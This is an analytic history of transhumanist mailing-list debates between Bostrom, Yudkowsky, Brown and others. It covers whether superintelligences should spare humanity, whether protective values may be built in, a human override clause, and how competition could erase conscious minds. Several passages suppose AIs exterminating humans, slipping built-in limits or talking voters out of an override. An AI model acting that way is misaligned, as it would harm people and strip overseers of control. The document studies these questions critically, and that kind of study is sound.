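Yudkowsky had told Bostrom that making sure superintelligences were kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children. On 7 December, Bostrom (1998) suggested that they agree to disagree. He wrote that even if it were slightly immoral to give special weight to human survival, we should do it anyway, "simply because we want to survive". He thought it was asking too much of people to deliberately arrange their own martyrdom, and he "would not vote for that policy".

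This seems contradictory, because an immoral act is one we shouldn't do. Bostrom may have meant that morality is only one consideration in what we should do. Or he may have meant that a moral theory that demands this much is wrong about our duties. Most people think it admirable to give a kidney to a stranger but not at all wrong to keep both, even though the stranger needs it more. Giving up one's life and the lives of everyone one knows is a far larger sacrifice.

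Whether the wish to survive is a good enough reason depends largely on the word "slightly". A wish to live can excuse using some resources that a successor would have used better, but few people would accept it as an excuse for keeping a trillion conscious machines in agony, even if humans could survive no other way. Yudkowsky's comparison with torture implies that the real case is closer to the second, but he didn't explain who would suffer if superintelligences were kind to us.

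The strength of Bostrom's defence also depends on who "we" are. It is strong for people now alive, almost all of whom want to go on living. It is weaker for the species, since many people have no strong feelings about whether there will be humans in ten thousand years. Bostrom himself wanted people to be free to change gradually into posthumans. His defence also has an advantage over den Otter's because "we" can vote. People who want one another to survive can cooperate, which isn't possible for people who each want to be the first superintelligence.

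### Survival as moral insurance

Bostrom meant his other argument to appeal even to someone who shared Yudkowsky's view of morality. He conceded that humans who refused to upload might waste resources, but thought the universe had enough for us to be generous. Sparing them would be a "moral insurance policy". If human life turned out to have great moral value, and we had let a selfish superintelligence destroy it, the result would be "hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did".

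Keeping humans alive as insurance would certainly take few resources. On Moravec's figures, an uploaded person with a simulated world needs about 10²⁰ atoms, so the six billion people of 1998 would have needed about six octillionths (6 × 10⁻²⁷) of the solar system. Yudkowsky happened to use almost the same fraction in March 1999. He imagined that killing humanity might frighten other species out of having their own Singularity if they found out. Even if only one species in a septillion did, he thought it would be "entirely logical" to use an octillionth of the available resources to run humans. He added that he would then commit suicide to free up his own share, unless even that might scare somebody. People who keep their bodies would need more resources, but the Earth has only about three millionths of the solar system's mass and catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

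To compare sparing humans with destroying them, let *g* be the probability that human existence is very good, with value *G*, and let *b* be the probability that it is very bad, with value −*B*. Let *c* be the cost of the resources. In the remaining cases human existence is worth nothing either way. Then:

value of sparing − value of destroying = *gG* − *bB* − *c*

Suppose that what the machines could do with all their resources is worth 1,000,000, and that humans use up a millionth of those resources, so *c* is 1. Let *G* and *B* both be 1,000. These numbers are invented to show what the argument depends on.

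| Chance that human existence is very good | Chance that it is very bad | Sparing humans for good | Sparing them until the answer is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 99 | 99 |
| 10% | 10% | −1 | 98 |
| 40% | 10% | 299 | 398 |
| 40% | 50% | −101 | 394 |

Bostrom is clearly right in the first row. Sparing humans is worth it as long as there is more than one chance in a thousand that they matter. In the second row, if human existence is just as likely to be terrible as wonderful, the two possibilities cancel out, and the tiny amount of resources saved becomes a reason to destroy humans. Yudkowsky had told Dubrovsky there was "no way of knowing whether life is good or bad", so he could accept everything Bostrom said about insurance and still decline the insurance. His 40% chance that human awareness is good wouldn't settle the matter either, because he didn't say how likely it was to be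 bad.

Bostrom could have given two good answers, but didn't. One is that a superintelligence able to destroy humanity could presumably cure depression and toothache instead. Destruction would be better only if human life were still bad after the machine had done everything it could to improve it, which is much less likely than life being bad now.

The other is that the machine can spare humans today and destroy them later, but can't easily bring them back once it has destroyed them. The last column of the table assumes that the machine eventually learns whether human existence is good, and that a bad human existence does only 10 units of harm in the meantime. Waiting is then far better than immediate destruction in every row, including the two where sparing humans permanently has a negative value. But this protects humans only until the machine learns the answer. Someone who agrees with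 Hughes would want to live even if human existence turned out to be bad, and would need Bostrom's previous argument for that.

Another problem is that a selfish superintelligence has no interest in guarding against a moral mistake. The argument therefore has to persuade the people who build the machine, and they would have to make it value human survival.

Chakrabarti (2025) nevertheless asks future AIs directly to spare humanity. He hopes that his "Epistle to the Successor", an update of a 2023 letter by James D. Miller and three co-authors, will end up in their training data. He argues that a machine that expects to learn a great deal more should keep its options open, because it may later discover a reason to value biological life, or even a universal morality that requires it. An AI that isn't conscious but might come to care about consciousness should also wait, since surviving humans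 might eventually build a conscious superintelligence. The machine might be able to resurrect humanity after destroying it, but that could take more resources than leaving people alone, and the resurrected humans would be less inclined to trust it.

This sensibly applies option value, the benefit of not closing off a choice before one knows more. But keeping humans alive gives no useful option to a machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand. It could also store human genomes and brain scans and get much of the same information with fewer resources. Surviving humans might also build a rival AI. Chakrabarti warns the machine that someone may already have built one, and a ruthless machine might take this as a reason to act quickly.

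Chakrabarti asks the AI to defer replacing humanity, "perhaps for hundreds of human years", but he doesn't ask it to leave humans in charge. His definition of replacing humanity explicitly excludes an AI that controls the accessible universe, as long as the chance that this causes much more suffering, enslavement or death is minimal.

He is right not to ask for more on these grounds, because the insurance argument works only when the insurance requires giving up little value. If a future under machine rule would be worth 1,000,000 and one under human rule 900,000, keeping humans in control would sacrifice 100,000, a hundred times what even a very good human existence is worth in the example. Somebody who wants human primacy has to argue that humans would govern better than the machines, or that control is worth having for some other reason.

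One such reason is that survival might depend on control. Den Otter wrote, "Survival requires control --the more the better". An AI that spared him on its first day could change its mind after a billion years, and he would have no defence. Someone replied in the thread "Otter vs. Yudkowsky" that control was only a subgoal of survival, and that it was illogical to insist on it when giving it up offered a better chance of surviving. This is logically correct, and people do hand control to surgeons, but they usually have some evidence about the surgeon.

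### Singer and Williams

The philosopher Peter Singer made the charge of speciesism famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argued that similar interests deserve similar consideration, no matter who has them. If a pig and a child feel the same amount of pain, the pain is equally bad, and discounting the pig's pain because of its species is like discounting a person's because of their race. Singer still thinks killing a person is worse than killing a mouse, because beings with plans for the future lose more by dying, and humans have many such plans.

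Den Otter's self-interest isn't speciesist. In November 1999 Yudkowsky called him the only person consistent enough to admit that not wanting AIs to become superintelligent meant not wanting any other human to either. Den Otter corrected him slightly, saying he didn't want anyone *or* anything to have a head start on him. The insurance argument isn't speciesist either, because the same reasoning would tell humans to spare chimpanzees or conscious machines if they might matter and keeping them took few resources. Only "simply because we want to survive" comes close to speciesism, and only if "we" means members of our species rather than the people who would die.

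Bernard Williams accepted the charge but denied that it was embarrassing. In "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death, he argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans are either important or unimportant, that we matter to ourselves, and that ethics is something humans do. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens, wiser than we are, who conclude that the world would be better off without us. Unlike the aliens in Alexander's fleet, they aren't thieves, so we can't complain about their motives. Williams thought the appropriate question was "Which side are you on?", and that a person who sided with the aliens against humanity would have misunderstood something.

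In March 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that if he and den Otter were superintelligences and an objective third mind decided that they needed killing, "we would agree and commit suicide". He believed that the question had a factual answer and that anyone who understood it would agree. Williams thought no such answer existed, so their dispute partly repeats the one about the flat Earth.

Singer replied that people ask "Which side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to stop others from thinking, and that a racist could ask it too. Williams had anticipated this, and held that "he's a human being" works as a reason by itself, whereas racists feel obliged to invent facts about the people they despise. That seems too generous to racists, many of whom have been content with "he's not one of us". But Singer's view also has a problem. If the aliens were right about total well-being, a person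 who counted every interest equally might have to help them, and most people would find this harder to accept than giving up meat.

The loyalty Williams defends can be more modest than the racist's. Someone can refuse to help destroy their own group without thinking that the group may exploit others, just as parents may save their own child first but may not steal another child's food. This modest form of the human prejudice supports resisting extermination, even by wise beings, but it does not justify preventing better minds from existing elsewhere.

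### Whether the case for delaying AI is speciesist

The same charge has recently come up among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them want to delay advanced AI. They usually argue that extinction would destroy nearly all the value of an enormous future, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth more than reaching that future a little sooner. Delay, they say, would reduce the risk by giving researchers time to make AI safer.

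One critic within the movement argues that this reasoning fits asteroids much better than AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nothing behind, but AIs that did so could build a civilization across the galaxy. An impartial utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible and doesn't mind whose it is, can't simply count that future as lost. The critic grants that one could argue AIs won't be conscious or will care less than we do about well-being, but says advocates of delay seldom make a serious case for either. He concludes that the standard argument rests on a preference for the human species.

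He does think it would be terrible for the people alive at the time to die, but he believes that their interests often favour speed, since advanced AI might cure ageing. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. If 68 million people a year died of causes that AI could have prevented, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or about 8.3% of the world's population, to avoid a 1% risk to everyone. Yudkowsky made essentially the same point in 1998 about the people who die every day, and his argument rests on the same assumptions. Some defenders of delay believe that each year of delay would reduce the risk by more than a percentage point, which would reverse the result.

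The critic tries to show that people don't care much about the species as such by offering a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone now alive enjoys a hundred years of utopia and dies peacefully, and then sentient aliens inherit the world. In the second, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and then new humans take over. He expects most people to choose the first, and he is probably right, but this shows only that they care more about a century of happiness than about the species. A fairer test would give everyone the same hundred years and vary only who comes next. Plenty of people would then choose humans, and Williams would see nothing wrong with that.

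Other effective altruists answered that they care about human values, and that AIs probably won't share them. A parent can expect to have much in common with the next generation, but not with an arbitrary machine. The critic replied that real AIs won't be arbitrary, because people will train them on human data, and that "human values" may be no more impartial a standard than "North American values". Still, preferring a future with friendship and fairness isn't speciesism, because a person with that preference would welcome machines that had these things and be appalled by humans who had lost them.

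A better reply doesn't depend on human values. The critic wants us to suspend judgment because an AI civilization might be far better or far worse than ours, but that uncertainty is a reason not to make an irreversible choice before finding out which it would be. This should matter most to an impartial utilitarian, because a few decades are a tiny part of a future that might last billions of years, and learning whether the successors would have lives worth living could affect all the rest. Bostrom's insurance argument likewise supports accepting a delay to guard against a bad outcome.

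Delay does much more harm this time, because people will die while they wait. The reply also works only if we use the delay to learn something about the successors' lives. If researchers spent it all on making AIs more obedient, humanity might end up safer, but an impartial utilitarian would know no more than before about whether replacing humans would be a loss.

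## Whether superior minds may be built to protect humans

Building an AI to protect humanity means choosing some of its values before it can choose for itself. On 7 December 1998, Bostrom proposed that people first "define a moral system that would place a great value on our own survival" and on our gradual change into posthumans. They would then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by that system.

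Bostrom didn't think anyone had to write down our whole moral system. Our morality is reflected in how we use words like "good" and "right", and he expected a superintelligence to work out from this what we meant and how we intended those words to apply to particular cases. The programmers would mainly have to give it the desire to follow that morality.

Yudkowsky thought the plan would go horribly wrong, and that it would be morally wrong even if it worked.

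### The rigid definition of "human"

Yudkowsky illustrated the practical objection with a machine that has a rigid definition of "human" and keeps people alive for trillions of years without letting them upload or relieve their boredom. Presumably, someone who edited boredom out of their brain would no longer fit the definition, so the machine would have failed to preserve a human. Yudkowsky imagined these people screaming forever and said he would prefer a quick death.

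He didn't think a more careful definition would help much, because as an AI redesigns itself, its makers' errors either cancel out, leaving it with correct answers, or compound. He feared that the errors would compound in a mind designed around somebody's chosen values, and he had no idea where such a mind would end up.

He gave such "coercions" a 1% chance of leading to paradise in cases where the alternative was extermination. He then divided that by 100, to one chance in 10,000, because people who enhanced their own intelligence would become superintelligences that nobody had programmed. To prevent this, somebody would have to forbid enhancement or impose the same coercions on human minds.

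If everyone will otherwise die, whether a plan with a 1% chance of success is worth trying depends on how likely it is to cause something worse than death. Suppose extermination is worth 0, paradise 100 and endless torment −100. The plan is then worth trying only if the chance of torment is below 1%. Yudkowsky thought people would "inevitably" create hells this way, which would rule the plan out, but he gave little argument for it.

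His case also depended on our chances without built-in protection. In March 1999 Yudkowsky called our treatment by superintelligences "a fifty-fifty coinflip". At those odds, protection is unnecessary half the time and saves us in one in a hundred of the remaining cases. It would lower our chances if it ruined more than one in a hundred of the cases that would have gone well without it. But the 50% mostly reflected his ignorance ("I just don't know"), and he later concluded that his own design would have wiped out humanity for nothing. If our chances without protection are close to zero, protection could not lower them much.

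The further factor of 100 is doubtful too. A superintelligence that protected people could stop an enhanced person from attacking others without changing that person's mind, just as the police can stop a burglar who still wants to steal.

### Bostrom's override clause

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the programmers got the values wrong. Bostrom conceded that humanity might be doomed, but he thought the risk of endless torment was slim and that safeguards could reduce it further. For example, the programmers could add a clause letting humans or their descendants democratically overrule the machine's other laws.

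This partly answers the practical objection. Programmers needn't foresee every mistake if people can correct mistakes later, and the people in Yudkowsky's example could vote to change the definition long before they had screamed for a trillion years. But the machine must also interpret the clause. If its definition of "human" is wrong, it may also refuse to count the votes of people who have uploaded. Its goals must also include obeying the clause, since a superintelligence without that goal could probably persuade voters not to use it.

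The clause does not answer the moral objection and probably strengthens it. A machine that merely valued human survival could still run the world, as long as it kept humans safe. The override lets humans overrule the machine, so it protects human primacy as well as survival.

Yudkowsky objected that making sure superintelligences were kind to us would be as immoral as torturing children, and more certainly evil. It is odd to be sure of this if nobody knows what morality requires.

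He also trusted superintelligences to protect humans if it was right for humans to survive. But Bostrom wanted to build in that protection because superintelligences might not do what was right. One of them could destroy something valuable because nobody had given it a reason not to.

### The 1996 warning

Yudkowsky had rejected a similar idea two years earlier, when he was 17. Someone on the list had suggested leaving certain values "inerasably etched on the newborn power". On 8 December 1996 Yudkowsky replied, in capitals, that this line of thought was "the greatest known danger to humanity". He said that nuclear war wasn't worth mentioning by comparison, and that even runaway nanotechnology might leave some survivors.

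He gave three reasons. He believed that superintelligences, which he called Powers, would be ethical because they could override their emotions. An unerasable urge to protect humans would interfere with that ability, and might produce a creature with the mind of a god and "the emotional maturity of a flatworm". He also expected the Power to find a way around the limit, and perhaps to turn on humanity and destroy it. Finally, even if the limit held, the result might be a well-meaning dictatorship that nobody could challenge, as in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", where robots built to protect people forbid almost everything worth doing.

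The second reason assumes that the Power would resent the limit. By 2000 Yudkowsky was asking other people how such a desire would get into an AI, and the same question applies here. The third reason is much better because it assumes only that the machine does what its makers told it to do. But it works best against a machine that puts protecting humans above everything else. Bostrom wanted survival to have great value alongside people's freedom to grow into posthumans, while the robots in Williamson's story had no comparable second goal.

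### "Posthuman mind control"

The dispute started again in February 1999, over a document meant to represent transhumanists in general. In *The FAQ is completed!*, Bostrom (1999) presented the first Transhumanist FAQ, with more than 15,000 words and at least 50 contributors, and asked the list for criticism. One sentence in the FAQ suggested that people could make "tolerance and respect for human well-being" core elements of a new mind's programming, as part of "an inviolable moral code".

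Yudkowsky wanted to add a warning that some people thought this would be "a hideous mistake" as programming, and that some also questioned its morality. He named Billy Brown, another list member, as an ally, and thought Moravec might be one too. Bostrom replied on 21 February that Moravec's *Robot* called for laws requiring robots to be "securely nice in the first place", and said they could be built to enjoy serving humankind. Yudkowsky had been relying on a 1986 book review in which Moravec asked why machines millions of times more intelligent than us should exist only to keep our "dim-witted minds in luxury". Moravec's two views were consistent, since he wanted tame machines to support us in retirement and expected wild ones to inherit the universe.

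On 23 February Brown called the FAQ's proposal "mind control", and the phrase became the thread's title. He pointed out that posthumans would be fully sentient, and thought that programming them to obey a fixed moral code was no different from programming our children or each other to obey one. He also thought it wouldn't work for long on minds that could modify themselves. He proposed giving the first posthumans only a thorough understanding of existing human moral codes and respect for them.

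Bostrom answered that shaping a child's values is different from changing another adult's. The adult already exists and may not want their values changed, so we may use only means such as persuasion. When parents bring up a child, or programmers choose a superintelligence's values, they are choosing which of several possible persons will exist. Bostrom assumed that this person would be happy with the values and have a life worth living. He added that a child with a posthuman's powers and no moral upbringing would be like a clever, egomaniac toddler with nuclear weapons.

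Others agreed that choosing an AI's values was not wrong in principle. Den Otter noted that everyone accepts some programming of children. He thought building separate superintelligences at all would be a big mistake, though, and wanted to make sure that the first ones were "*us*". Michael Lorrey argued that altering an existing being against its will violated extropian principles, but that designing one that didn't exist yet was no worse than choosing a child's genes. Brown called this "interesting, and rather disturbing".

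He was right to find it disturbing. If we wrong nobody by choosing the values of a mind that doesn't exist yet, it seems we would also wrong nobody by designing a brilliant mind that wanted only to scrub our floors. It would be happy with its values, and its life might be worth living. Most people would still think badly of parents who did this to a child, so Bostrom's argument must be incomplete. But his actual proposal was far more modest. A person isn't a servant just because they would never murder anyone, and we don't usually think that parents stunt a child by raising them that way.

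The moral disagreement with Brown soon shrank. Bostrom said on 24 February that he wanted the machine to hold respect for human rights among its deepest values, and didn't think it would want to give that up. He said he wasn't proposing to stop it from thinking about morality or changing its values. Brown replied that the word "inviolable" had misled him, and that it was reasonable to give high priority to a few core ideas, such as not killing people without a very pressing reason. The next day Brown suggested calling a set of values a "motivation system" if its owner could examine and revise it, and a "mind control system" if special software prevented this. By that standard, Bostrom was proposing a motivation system.

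### Whether the values would last

Yudkowsky and Brown still thought posthumans would replace any values people gave them. Bostrom had told Brown that a mind doesn't want to change its fundamental values, just as Brown wasn't trying to abolish his own survival instinct. Yudkowsky answered that he *was* trying to abolish his, because evolution probably hadn't matched it to what was right. He believed posthumans would find their own goals by reasoning about what was probably good, whatever goals they started with. He asked Bostrom at least not to add safeguards against changing the goals, since "if you're right, it won't make a difference".

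Bostrom more or less accepted this argument when he said that the machine should be free to change. But a safeguard could make a difference even if he was right. A mind that loves humans might accidentally damage its own values while rewriting its code, and would be glad of some protection. Lorrey worried instead about AIs that started without human values, and asked how many people they would destroy while relearning what had taken us a long time and many lives to learn.

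Brown thought the values would go wrong even without a programming accident. He imagined an AI that starts with the rule that harming humans is wrong, extends it to all living things, and decides that killing cows is as bad as killing people. If its rules also allow force to prevent murder, it might blow up a McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom replied that the makers of a superintelligence could avoid this by giving it the desire to interpret all its values as they had intended.

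This is also Bostrom's best answer to the rigid definition. People who asked a machine to keep humans alive obviously didn't intend for those humans to scream endlessly, and a superintelligence would know that. The programmers would still have to correctly give it the desire to do what they intended, and their intentions may not cover every case. Someone who never thought about uploading, for example, may have had no intention about whether uploads count as human.

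Part of the dispute was about the word "fundamental". On 28 February Yudkowsky wrote that his own fundamental values had changed from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity, and finally to doing what is right. He expected an AI to keep only the last of these. Bostrom thought that "do what is right" was close to "do what is the best thing to do", which is empty. He also doubted that values people gave up so easily had been fundamental. He suggested they might have been official policies, like a cause people profess but wouldn't suffer torment and death for.

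To explain what he meant, Bostrom described a robot on a computer screen. It has a list that assigns a number to every possible state of its little world, and a module that simulates all its possible moves ten steps ahead and picks the sequence that leads to the highest number. A smarter version looks further ahead and also sets itself intermediate goals. It can revise these goals when they stop being useful, but it judges the revisions by the list, so it has no reason to revise the list itself. The example shows how a mind could get much smarter without changing what it ultimately wants.

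Yudkowsky replied that the human mind doesn't work that way, which Bostrom readily granted. Yudkowsky argued that people hold purposes much as they hold beliefs, and drop them when the justification fails. To test this, he used Bostrom's stated values, which included wanting everyone to have the chance of more "blissful" states of consciousness. He asked whether Bostrom would change his mind or refuse to listen if a Power appeared and said that all Powers shared exactly these values, except for bliss.

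Bostrom said he might conclude that he had misdescribed what he wanted. This answer is sensible but creates a problem for his plan. A machine could keep its fundamental values in his sense and still decide, after talking to other superintelligences, that "human survival" had been a poor description of them. If "fundamental" values are by definition the ones a mind wouldn't want to change, the difficulty is making sure that caring about humans is one of them. Bostrom called it an open question whether this was possible, but he felt that with enough care people could probably avoid mistakes that would lead AIs to exterminate humans.

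Brown was prepared to accept whatever happened. He thought posthumans wouldn't suddenly become psychotic, and that if they adopted a morality we disliked, it would be because our own values naturally led there. He suggested that this was "as much as we have any right to expect". Bostrom answered that if competition produced selfish AIs that killed us and took our resources, then "emphatically NO, we have a right to expect more". Brown's suggestion is most attractive if posthumans change their values through reasoning that we would accept if we could follow it. But he also expected values to mutate as minds redesigned themselves, and we have no reason to endorse a change in values that is merely accidental.

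### What Yudkowsky would oppose

Yudkowsky agreed with Bostrom about selfish AIs. He didn't intend to let "a bunch of selfish, badly programmed" minds below the human level wipe out humanity, because humans might have intrinsic moral value. Bostrom asked whether Yudkowsky would say the same about minds above the human level.

On 2 March 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he was content to let transhumans make their own judgments, but that he would not help them and would "actively oppose ANY attempt to wipe out humanity". He saw no conflict between the two positions, because anything intelligent enough to exterminate humanity without risking a horrible mistake should be able to do it despite his opposition.

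This makes Yudkowsky's resistance a kind of test that foolish exterminators would fail and wise ones would pass. But it tests power rather than wisdom, since a badly programmed machine with a large enough head start could also defeat him, and its victory wouldn't show that humanity had deserved to die. Resisting is still much better than standing aside, because it would stop at least some of the mistakes. But if such mistakes are worth resisting after the machine exists, they are also worth trying to prevent while people are still choosing its values, as Bostrom wanted to do.

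### How the Transhumanist FAQ changed

Bostrom accepted one of Yudkowsky's other suggestions for the FAQ, some lines on whether eternal life would be boring, which are still in version 3.0. He was less enthusiastic about the warning against built-in values, and said it looked like an ideal comment for CritLink, a tool for attaching remarks to web pages.

Version 3.0 of the Transhumanist FAQ, which appears in Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, discusses whether posthumans or superintelligent machines would threaten unaugmented humans. It recommends building a superintelligence with "friendliness to humans as its top goal". Much of the text must predate this version, since it refers to a supercomputer due in 2005 as a future machine. The text was probably largely in place by version 2.1, *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom 2003).

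| | 1999 wording | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What to build in | Tolerance and respect for human well-being | Friendliness to humans |
| Its status | Part of an "inviolable moral code" | The "top goal" |
| Strength of the advice | We "could make sure" of it | A superintelligence "should" have it |
| Before switching it on | Not mentioned in the sentence | Builders must make a strong case that launching it is safer than the alternatives |

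The answer in the FAQ, transhumanism's standard introduction, no longer uses the word that had bothered Brown, and its advice is firmer. It does not warn that the whole idea might be immoral. It cites Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) in support of a top goal of friendliness, and the FAQ thanks him for substantive comments on version 2.0. A few years earlier, in 1996, he had thought that a single goal of protecting humans, placed above all others, could destroy us.

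The FAQ treats people who enhance themselves as a smaller threat. It predicts a continuum of abilities instead of two hostile species, and points out that the tallest 90% of people could already enslave the shortest 10% but don't, because laws and institutions hold society together. This is reassuring about modest enhancements but less so about large ones, because tall people aren't much more powerful than short people and need their cooperation as much as anyone's. The FAQ distinguishes this from the case of a being capable of taking over the planet, where it focuses on the being's goals instead of on institutions.

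### Enough room, and the question of who decides

Bostrom's insurance argument relied on humans needing only a tiny share of the universe's resources. If the only conflict were over matter and energy, and everyone's needs stayed fixed, superintelligences could leave us the Earth and lose very little.

The machines' needs might grow. The FAQ points out that if nothing can travel faster than light, the resources within a civilization's reach grow at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially and so eventually outrun them. If machines use a billionth of the solar system's matter and double their use every year, they will need all of it in 30 years. If they start with a billionth of a billionth, it will take 60. Abundance therefore doesn't protect humans for long unless the machines limit their growth or respect our share however crowded they become. The FAQ's own remedy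 is population control, "whether spontaneous or imposed", and imposing it would require an enforcer.

The FAQ also expresses hope that people who want a traditional life can form independent, secluded societies, but says their autonomy must be balanced against outsiders' security and the protection of vulnerable people inside. If a secluded village decided to build its own superintelligence, the posthumans outside would have good reason to stop it, just as we would stop a village from building a nuclear bomb. The villagers could live as they liked in most respects, but outsiders could overrule them.

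Bostrom's override clause would give the final say to humans and their descendants. Moravec thought it a "matter of life and death to humans" that robots not vote on the laws by which they are governed and taxed. But the FAQ rejects speciesism and holds that posthuman persons could have at least the same moral status as humans. On that view, a machine's not being human isn't enough reason to deny it a vote. A better reason is that the machine might be dangerous, but this reason weakens the more its makers succeed in giving it humane values.

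Restricting the vote to human descendants might not keep humans in control. An upload is presumably a human descendant, and software is easy to copy. In 1999 there were about six billion people, so an upload who made slightly more than six billion copies of itself could have outvoted everyone else.

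## What would make a future without humans good or bad

Anyone willing to let humans lose control of the future, or die out, for something better has to explain what would make it better. In 1998 Yudkowsky hoped to leave that question to a superintelligence. But people have to choose its goals first, and for that they need some idea of which futures are worth having. Transhumanists appealed to at least four measures: pleasant experience, achievement, satisfied desires, and particular goods such as love and art.

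### Four measures

The simplest measure is pleasure. If only pleasure matters, a happy machine is worth as much as an equally happy person. The philosopher David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, uses this measure in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto for abolishing suffering through biotechnology. Pearce argues that natural selection made us miserable because anguish helped our ancestors spread their genes, and that feedback in the brain would leave most of us periodically bored or depressed even in the Garden of Eden.

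Yudkowsky considered a version of this view in his message to Bostrom of 4 December 1998. He described a chain of reasoning in which the qualia, or felt qualities, of pleasure and pain are "physically real positive-value and negative-value goals". Pain would then be bad in the way that an electron is negatively charged, whatever anyone thought about it. This would fill a gap in his argument. He had admitted that we have no perceptions of value, but on this view we would perceive it whenever we burned a hand. He claimed only that the reasoning agreed fairly well with society's ordinary rules, not that he knew it was right. Even if pain is bad in this way, a superintelligence that felt none might never find out, or might not care.

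Nobody on the lists seems to have argued that achievement or complexity is all that matters. More's definition of extropy comes closest, since intelligence, information and order could all increase without anyone enjoying them. Moravec's delight in how much thinking the solar system could support is similar. Valuing achievement or complexity is appealing because it explains why a galaxy full of creatures as simple as oysters would be disappointing, even if they were all blissful.

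Den Otter and Paul Hughes cared most about satisfying desires. They wanted to live and didn't think they needed a further reason. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) used a more refined version of this view, from the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's theory, something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. A child who has only heard nursery rhymes may already value string quartets in this sense. Bostrom argued that some posthuman ways of living may likewise be values for us now, although our brains can't yet appreciate them. Transhumanists could then explore such lives to help humans realize their own ideals, without favouring posthumans over humans.

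This measure needs a rule about whose desires to include. A machine that wants only to count grains of sand would be fully satisfied if it had enough sand, but few people would call that a very good future.

The last measure is a list of goods. Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) gives more than a dozen examples, including love, friendship, raising children, jokes, dancing, philosophy and sport. Goertzel also proposed a list. Bostrom's list describes what humans happen to enjoy, but most of it doesn't require a human body, so a machine that loved its friends and wrote poems for them would score well on this measure.

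### How competition could remove what we value

In 2004, Bostrom announced on SL4 that he had finished the essay, which had been half-written since 2001. In it, he challenged the belief that evolution tends towards more complex, intelligent and valuable life. He thought evolution might keep producing complexity and intelligence while eliminating everything we care about.

The argument begins with the fact that competition favours whatever gains resources and makes copies of itself. Humans enjoy music and friendship because the dispositions behind them helped our ancestors reproduce in their environment, or at least didn't hinder them much. Nothing guarantees that this will continue. Bostrom called minds that live in ways we value "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing, and contrasted them with minds that devote everything to fitness. If the second kind is even slightly more efficient,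 it will come to dominate.

A small difference in spending can leave one population far larger than another, even if neither attacks the other. In an invented example, two equal populations of uploads reinvest what they earn. One spends a little on concerts and grows by 9% a year, while the other spends nothing on them and grows by 10%. After a thousand years, the second population is about 9,000 times as large as the first.

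Bostrom's first scenario is the Mindless Outsourcers. People upload, and engineers learn to separate the parts of a mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Standardized parts work together better, so they earn more. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic because it can rent a better arithmetic module, then hires a module to put its thoughts into words, and finally one to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on thinking for themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans, and the others outcompete them. Perhaps no efficient arrangement of modules is conscious. The economy would then be richer and more intricate than ours, but it would contain nobody whose welfare matters. A future that starts out much like future B, in which everyone uploads, could in this way become future D, the world of machines without experience.

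Kaj Sotala discussed this scenario in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), which lists limits that might preserve human nature, including an inability to become mindless outsourcers. He also compared AIs that don't have to respect human life to "Spiegelman's monsters". These were strands of viral RNA that the biologist Sol Spiegelman kept copying in test tubes, where they no longer had to infect anything. Shorter strands copied faster, so the RNA lost most of its length.

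In Bostrom's other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious, but the fittest way of life is intense, repetitive drudgery that slightly improves some measure of economic output. Bostrom thought such a world would still lack most of what gives life its value.

Whether he was right depends on the measure. A decade later, in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warned against projecting our feelings onto emulated workers. Most of us would hate to work constantly and never see our families again, but the emulations might not. If they loved their work, their world would rank highly on Pearce's measure but still seem bleak to anyone who used the list of goods.

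Minds made of software might be able to inspect one another directly, and then they wouldn't need art or humor to show their intelligence. This weakens the hope that art and humor will survive because they advertise a healthy brain, as a peacock's tail advertises a healthy peacock.

If evolution was heading this way, Bostrom saw one possible remedy in a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. A singleton could change what competition rewards, for example by taxing joyless beings and subsidizing everyone else. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he had warned that such an evolutionary process or a race to colonize space might be impossible to stop once it began, and that preventing it from starting might be the only feasible way to avoid the outcome.

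The remedy is also dangerous, and the same 2002 paper lists a misguided world government and a repressive global regime among the ways to ruin humanity's future. Human primacy wouldn't be enough to avoid the original problem, though, because the uploads who outsource their minds start out as people in full control of their own affairs, and each of their decisions makes sense. People would have to control what they do collectively, and a singleton that did this for them needn't be run by humans.

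### Whether anyone should remove experience from minds

Some SL4 members didn't think the loss of experience would be a misfortune. Michael Wilson (2004), who counted himself among the people trying to build AI, replied to several of them on 1 October. He welcomed Bostrom's essay but regarded qualia, and human subjectivity in general, as irrational flaws that exist because people are bad at observing their own minds.

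Another member, Jeff Medina, had argued that removing qualia from a mind would gain nothing, since blind people are no fitter than sighted ones. If pain clouds thinking, he said, the problem is the link between the two. Medina also doubted that anyone could remove consciousness from a sufficiently intelligent mind that thinks about its own thoughts. Wilson answered that removing it was possible, "if silly", and that a mind designed for perfect rationality would be more aware of its own workings than we are. He said that restricting a mind to what humans would recognize as subjective experience would make it less efficient, perhaps massively.

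Medina's comparison with blindness misses the point, because a blind person lacks information that a sighted person has. A camera can detect red without, as far as we know, experiencing redness, and the question is whether the experience adds anything. But Wilson also confused subjective experience with flaws in thinking when he described subjectivity as a bundle of biases, mental blocks and ad hoc self-images. A mind could lose all of these and still feel something, just as people still feel pain after they learn to reason better about it. Wilson admitted he didn't know whether a mind would count as having removed qualia if it kept them out of its main reasoning but not out of its introspection.

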